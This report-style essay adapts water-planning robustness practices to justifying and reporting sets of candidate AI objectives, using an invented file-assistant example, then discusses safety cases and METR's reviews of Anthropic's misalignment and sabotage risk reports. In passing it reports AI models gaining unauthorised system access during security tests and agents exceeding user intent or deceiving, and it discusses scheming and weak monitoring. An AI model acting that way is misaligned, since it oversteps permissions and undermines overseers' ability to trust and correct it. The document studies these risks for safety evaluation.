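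One objection to giving every theory equal influence is that we can be unfair to people but not to theories, so a theory on which a decision is trivial should perhaps have little influence on it. Giving candidate objectives equal influence makes more sense if each one represents a person than if they are all guesses about what one person wants.

All these methods also need a list of options or decisions. A narrow method rescales the theories separately for each decision, which can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. A broad method uses one scale for all the decisions a person might face, with each decision weighted by its prior probability. This lets some decisions matter more to one theory than to another, but the developer then has to justify a set of decisions as well as a set of objectives.

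In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong defends the range method because it is the only one of five natural methods whose results never change when somebody lists an option twice. With variance normalisation, the maximum regrets in the original three-column table are 1.22 for A and 1.39 for B, so the planner chooses A. If the planner lists A a second time under another name, the regrets become 1.41 for A and 1.36 for B, and the choice switches to B. With range normalisation, they stay at 0.50 for A and 0.57 for B, so the planner chooses A in both cases.

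A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving a dollar the same value under every theory, but noticed that this can leave a theory with fewer and fewer resources. When less money goes to a theory with diminishing returns, each extra dollar has more value under that theory, so the method reduces the theory's weight and even less money goes to it. The commenter still thought the idea reasonable for learning what people value. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises the more general problem that methods that avoid direct comparisons between theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the person takes seriously.

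No normalisation is clearly right, so a developer who uses one is making another choice that readers should be able to examine.

### Practices that carry over

Four of the planners' practices survive all five differences, some with changes:

- **Publishing the set with reasons for each exclusion.** This requires no agreed bounds and no common unit. It matters more for objectives than for flows, because some of the reasons will be moral ones.
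- **Searching for failures and adding what turns up.** The search has to be as strong as the optimiser, and people need to check the verdicts. It should happen before deployment if a mistake would be hard to reverse.
- **Repeating the comparison with other sets.** Developers should vary the scales too. In the table above, minimax regret chooses A unless a point in the first column is worth less than a quarter of a point in the others. Readers can judge that condition without agreeing on an exact exchange rate.
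- **Reporting results separately for each objective.** If the goal is 52, dividing the first column by ten turns its goal into 5.2, and the same options pass as before. Somebody still has to set each goal, and a person who demands more will see more failures.

The share of objectives under which a policy succeeds carries over less well. Even where it works like a count of votes, it doesn't measure safety, because an optimiser can seek out the failures. Info-gap robustness is also hard to transfer, because the distance between two reward functions depends on how the developer scales them. Adaptive plans carry over only where people can notice an error in time to correct it.

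## Justifying, stress-testing and reporting a candidate-objective set

In an invented case, a company wants an AI assistant to edit its files by updating price lists, merging contract drafts and clearing out old folders. The developer doesn't know how staff would trade speed against the risk of losing something permanently, or how literally they want the assistant to take their instructions. This case is enough to try out the planners' practices one at a time. Nobody seems to have carried out the whole procedure on a real AI system, though researchers have tested several of its parts.

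The developer compares three policies. The Direct policy carries out instructions immediately. The Copies policy saves and checks a copy of every file before changing it. The Asks policy waits for a person's approval before any irreversible change. Testers give each policy the same 300 jobs and score it on three qualities, each from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Speed | Reversibility | Literalness |
|---|---|---|---|
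| Direct | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Copies | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| Asks | 20 | 90 | 60 |

Each candidate objective gives these qualities weights that add up to 100%, and a policy's score is the weighted average. The goal is a score of 55, because staff in the trial tended to redo work that scored lower. The developer hopes to claim that Copies reaches 55 under every objective in the set.

### Eight objectives and their sources

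The developer interviews three departments about how much each quality matters to them. Other staff choose between pairs of finished jobs, and the developer fits weights to two groups of similar choices. Two more objectives come from the help desk's records of requests to recover lost files.

| Objective | Source | Speed, reversibility, literalness | Direct | Copies | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
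| Sales | Interview | 60, 20, 20 | 76 | 60 | 42 |
| Accounts | Interview | 40, 30, 30 | 69 | 65 | 53 |
| Legal | Interview | 20, 30, 50 | 69 | 69 | 61 |
| Group 1 | Paired choices | 50, 40, 10 | 62 | 64 | 52 |
| Group 2 | Paired choices | 30, 50, 20 | 55 | 69 | 63 |
| Design | Recovery requests | 10, 70, 20 | 41 | 75 | 77 |
| Engineering | Recovery requests | 20, 60, 20 | 48 | 72 | 70 |
| Literal | Added to fill a gap | 10, 10, 80 | 83 | 69 | 59 |

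Copies meets the goal under all eight objectives, with a lowest score of 60. Direct misses it under two and Asks under three.

Designers can record the source of every objective in the candidate set, as the Bureau of Reclamation does for all 400 of its flow sequences. Some AI methods already make this possible. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, for example, each reward model comes from one group within the preference data.

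The developer uses rival sources because each has a weakness. People struggle to put numbers on what they want, so the interviews are imprecise. Staff who compare finished jobs may not notice that a file has disappeared, while the help desk mostly hears from people who have lost one. Planners also use rival sources for river flows. Lazzati and Metelli keep only the reward functions that fit all the feedback, but a planner would keep the disagreements, since two sources may describe different people. Keeping disagreements among candidate objectives seems to be only a proposal so far.

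None of the first seven objectives gives literal instructions more than half the weight, so the developer adds one that does. The Drying with Variability group filled a similar gap in the Colorado flows. If there were many more qualities to cover, the developer could use Kennard-Stone sampling to pick the additions. AI researchers have deliberately filled gaps in sets of training mazes, but apparently not in sets of objectives.

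Finally, the developer logs every exclusion:

- A sales manager wanted 85% of the weight on speed, 10% on reversibility and 5% on literalness. The developer left this out because it described a single product launch.
- An employee wanted old drafts to vanish before an audit. The developer refused on moral grounds.
- Twelve interviews nearly repeated the accounts objective and would only have inflated the count of successes.

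When the Bureau of Reclamation removed 996 wet sequences, it published its criteria and its reason. A developer can also score the excluded members. Under the sales manager's objective, Copies scores 54, just short of the goal. The claim therefore depends on excluding that objective, which readers could not have guessed from a guarantee of 60. Logging exclusions this way also seems untried for AI objectives.

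### Testing the set

A second team builds another set without seeing the first. It watches which of the assistant's edits the staff reverse, redo or leave alone, and infers six objectives, one of which puts 70% of the weight on speed.

| Set | Direct, lowest score | Copies, lowest score | Asks, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 60 | 42 |
| Rebuilt | 41 | 58 | 38 |

Copies comes first under both sets and stays above 55, so the claim holds. The other two policies swap places, which lowers Kendall's tau-b to 0.33 but doesn't change the decision. The claim would fail if Copies dropped below 55. If another policy came first, the developer would also have to defend the choice of Copies. McPhail and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for plans. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot on AI crises also compared rankings, but it varied the decision rule instead of the set.

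Next, the developer removes one source at a time.

| Source removed | Copies, lowest score | Policy with the smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Copies, 16 |
| Interviews | 64 | Copies, 14 |
| Paired choices | 60 | Copies, 16 |
| Recovery requests | 60 | Direct, 14 |
| Gap-filling objective | 60 | Copies, 16 |

Removing objectives from the set can never lower a policy's guarantee, so this test can't refute the claim that Copies meets the goal. It can show which evidence the choice between the policies depends on. Without the recovery requests, Direct also meets the goal under every remaining objective and has the smaller maximum regret. If both departments had lost their files in the same server failure, the case against Direct would be very weak.

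Regret also depends on the convention that every objective's weights add up to 100%. Direct would overtake Copies if a point under the two help-desk objectives were worth less than about 44% of a point under the others. Removing each source in turn naturally extends the practice of ranking plans with several sets, but it is only a proposal for candidate objectives.

The developer then asks outsiders what the set leaves out. Customers whose records are in the files point out that when they ask the company to delete their data, they want the data gone. Testers go back over the 300 jobs and score this new quality, erasure, at 90 for Direct, 80 for Asks and 10 for Copies. If erasure gets 20% of the weight and the other weights shrink in proportion, Copies misses the goal under three of the eight objectives. Under the sales objective, it misses the goal whenever erasure gets more than 10%. The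 claim therefore fails. The earlier tests could not have shown this because every objective in both sets ignored erasure.

Planners get such proposals from people with different interests, as when the Colorado River District asked for tests with smaller voluntary savings. A company could also look for missing qualities in real incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An assistant that broke into a locked folder to finish an edit might score well on speed and literalness, so staying within its permissions should probably be another quality. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,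 grades the agent incidents in its June 2026 progress report on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and how deceptive it was. Those grades would be a good place to look for qualities that a set omits.

Robust decision making calls for revising a plan after it fails, so the developer makes the copies expire after a week. The new policy, Expiring Copies, scores 50 for speed and 70 for each of the other three qualities. The developer also doubles the set to 16 by including every objective twice, once without erasure and once with 20% of the weight on it. Because three of the four qualities have the same score, only the weight on speed matters:

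score = 70 − 20 × the weight on speed.

The lowest score is now 58, under the sales objective without erasure, compared with 56 in the rebuilt set. Direct still has the smaller maximum regret if the developer removes the recovery requests.

To find where the new policy fails, the developer scores it under 1,000 weightings spread evenly over the four qualities. The policy misses the goal in about 16 of them, which PRIM would describe as "more than 75% of the weight on speed". Despite a success rate of 98.4%, the assistant fails people for whom speed matters more than three times as much as everything else together. The claim would fail if anyone in the set gave speed that much weight. Researchers have run such searches on many water plans, but the search over objectives is still only a proposal.

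The search also has to cover what the assistant does. Suppose it normally drafts 20 versions of an edit and keeps the one that scores highest. Testers let it choose from 200 versions in each of 300 new jobs, and people check the chosen edits for any that every objective approves but staff would reject. They find none. If one job in a hundred produced such an edit, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding even one would mean that the objectives share an error and the developer has to revise the set. The AI field has more experience with this kind of search than the planners do, since Coste and colleagues ran much larger ones against reward models.

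In the last test, the developer looks for the nearest objective that breaks the claim. The idea comes from info-gap robustness, but the developer describes the objective itself instead of giving a distance. The sales department puts 60% of the weight on speed, and the policy fails above 75%. The excluded sales manager, at 85%, would get a score of 53. The developer asks 60 employees whether speed ever matters to them more than three times as much as everything else combined, which is equivalent to a weight above 75%. Four say it does, but only during product launches. A claim about all the company's work would therefore be false, so the developer limits it to work outside launches. Regan and Boutilier's software runs a related test on simulated users by finding the reward function under which the current policy has the most regret.

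### A template for the report

The developer can now report the claim in six lines.

| Line | Entry for the file assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim, in conditional form | If a user's objective is in the set, Expiring Copies scores at least 58. The goal is 55. The claim does not cover product launches. |
| The set and its makers | 16 objectives. The developer built them from three interviews, two groups of paired choices and two departments' recovery requests, and added one to fill a gap. Customers proposed erasure. |
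| Exclusions | 14. One launch-week objective, under which the policy fails. One wish to hide drafts from auditors, refused on moral grounds. Twelve near-copies. |
| Failure conditions | Speed matters more than three times as much as everything else together, or the testers' scores are more than 3 points too high. |
| Results under rival sets | Lowest score 56 in a second team's set. Without the recovery requests, Direct has the smaller maximum regret. |
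| What would reopen the claim | A department redoes more than a tenth of the assistant's edits in a month, or somebody needs a file after its copy has expired. |

Planners publish all of this in some form, though rarely in one place. Two other Bureau of Reclamation practices would help when the developer updates the assistant. Reclamation kept the Stress Test flows partly for continuity with earlier studies, and the developer could likewise keep one group of objectives unchanged across versions so that scores stay comparable. Reclamation also uses the flows with a drying trend as a reference group in every analysis of what makes a plan fail, which helps readers judge how likely a bad outcome is if the present trend continues. The developer could use the largest department's objectives as the reference group for the assistant.

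### Safety cases and the people who read them

A claim like this could be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for hazardous equipment, and some AI companies now write similar documents. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that these documents increasingly fail to reflect what anybody understands. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Now companies are in a hurry, and AI can write a coherent case that no person has thought through.

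Their remedy has two documents. The first sets out the basis for understanding the decision, including whether the argument is valid, rests on facts, and agrees with outside sources. It also lists what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that are true enough for the purpose. The file assistant depends on a large simplification, that people's wishes are weighted averages. A lawyer might think that no amount of speed makes up for losing a signed contract. If many employees agreed, the simplification would not be true enough, and the developer would need a separate rule for contracts.

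The second document is a personal statement by whoever makes the decision. It gives evidence that this person can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. It also lists what the person does not understand and whether that matters. For the file assistant, a manager could try to predict what happens if a team puts 80% of the weight on speed. The correct prediction is that the policy scores 54 and misses the goal. A manager who expects it to pass because "it was tested on 1,000 objectives" has not understood the claim.

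Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the risk of scheming, in which an agent secretly works against its operators. They started from an existing safety case by Google DeepMind, and working through it led them to change both the system's design and the argument, and to withdraw an inherited claim about oversight. They also raised three timing problems: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim is still in force, and code that has already shipped in a product. They did not give the tests of understanding to real decision-makers, so their work shows that people can write such documents but not that the documents improve decisions.

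Stating confidence is also hard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its claims in words, and rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in Anthropic's models "very unlikely". In the four supporting claims, it rates such misalignment "unlikely" twice and "somewhat unlikely" twice. Four weaker judgements can add up to a stronger one if the evidence for them is independent. If two independent pieces of evidence each halve the odds of a problem, together they cut the odds to a quarter of what they were, but if the second only repeats the first, the odds are only halved. A reader therefore needs to know how the evidence overlaps, just as a reader of the file assistant's report needs to know that both objectives against Direct came from the help desk.

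### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers have examined several of these reports. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. They released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

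In the latest review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes accepted as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low for models up to July 2026. They did so mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

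A conclusion that rests on the models' limited ability does not hold for long. In the template's form, the conclusion would be that the risk is low if the models cannot yet do certain things, and it would need to be reconsidered once a test showed that a new model could do them. An argument based on the models' aims would not become outdated in the same way, but the reviewers found that argument inadequate.

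Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different section of an earlier report, the February 2026 argument about AI automating research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

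By November the margin was smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time METR had extensive access to private data. However, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is a useful model for an exclusions log, because readers learn that something is missing even when they can't see it.

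### What companies publish about objectives

The eight main claims in the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report concern hidden capabilities, several kinds of misalignment, the chance of containing the harm, and deliberate tampering. None is about which objectives users might hold or which goals a model might have acquired. The report sorts misalignment by whether the company knows about it and by whether it affects a model's behaviour in all contexts or only some. The seventh claim, that "threat modeling is sufficient", comes closest to claiming that a set is complete, but that set contains ways things could go wrong rather than possible objectives.

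This is reasonable for the report's purpose. A company worried about sabotage wants safeguards that work whatever goal a model has, and a list of goals might give false comfort. But such a report can't support a claim that an assistant serves its users' intended objectives. Companies' system cards, the documents that accompany new models, also describe behaviour. Anthropic says its earlier cards had already described a fault that later appeared in the security tests, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A developer can use such a card to add a quality to the set, but not to find the range of weights that users would put on it.

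Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation, thinks it is too early to focus on auditing such claims and would rather have companies and outside investigators produce and publish much more concrete evidence. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could form their own views and judge whether the evaluators did their work well.

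That seems right for questions where nobody yet knows what to measure. A claim about a file assistant is narrower, and the company can already observe how often staff reverse the assistant's edits. Companies can also publish facts that embarrass them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights the August report's disclosure of a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. So secrecy alone doesn't explain why nobody lists candidate objectives, since a developer with a single reward model has no list to publish.

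### Cost, precision and sets chosen to pass

Once people have scored the jobs, a developer can test thousands of objectives with almost no extra work by reweighting the scores. Adding a new quality takes longer. If it takes five minutes to score one policy on one job for erasure, three policies and 300 jobs take 75 hours. That is modest for a product used by a whole company, but a general-purpose model would need a different set for every important use. Ongoing monitoring may be harder to sustain. Mengesha warns that indicators need continuous resources, without which monitoring decays into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. The template's last line is useful only if someone counts how many edits each department redoes.

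A developer can limit the work, as Regan and Boutilier did, by asking only questions whose answers could change the decision. For Expiring Copies, the only such question is how much speed matters. Whether the legal department puts 30% or 40% of the weight on reversibility makes no difference as long as its weight on speed stays the same.

The objection about false precision is more serious. The figure of 58 depends on testers' judgements, so it is less exact than it looks. If every quality score could be off by 5 points, the true figure could be from 53 to 63, and the developer could not claim that the policy meets the goal. Errors also move the failure boundary. If the policy's true speed score is 45 instead of 50, it fails when speed has more than 60% of the weight, which puts the sales department right at the boundary. The report should therefore give the margin of error with the score,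 as the template does.

Replacing the numbers with words would not solve this, because a phrase such as "acceptable to most users" hides the same uncertainty and nobody can check it. In this example, the number mainly shows how thin the margin is. A developer who can't keep the errors below 3 points should report that the test was inconclusive.

A developer who wants to pass could also interview only patient people, or lower the goal after seeing the scores. Fixing the goal, the sources and the exclusion rules before the tests would make this harder. Developers could borrow two features of Mengesha's proposed registry of crisis plans, in which companies would file their plans in a standard, time-stamped form and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. A similar panel could add objectives to a developer's set. Under the worst-case rule, though, one absurd addition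 can defeat any policy, so the developer would need a right to object, and the log would record the objection and its reason.

Independent evaluators could check the log itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Such access would let an evaluator see objectives that a developer rejected and never mentioned. The company still controls what the evaluator may publish about its private information, but METR kept the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. Similarly, a reviewer of the file assistant could report that the developer excluded 14 objectives and that the policy would fail under two of them, the launch-week objective and the wish to hide drafts from auditors. The policy is supposed to fail under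 the second.
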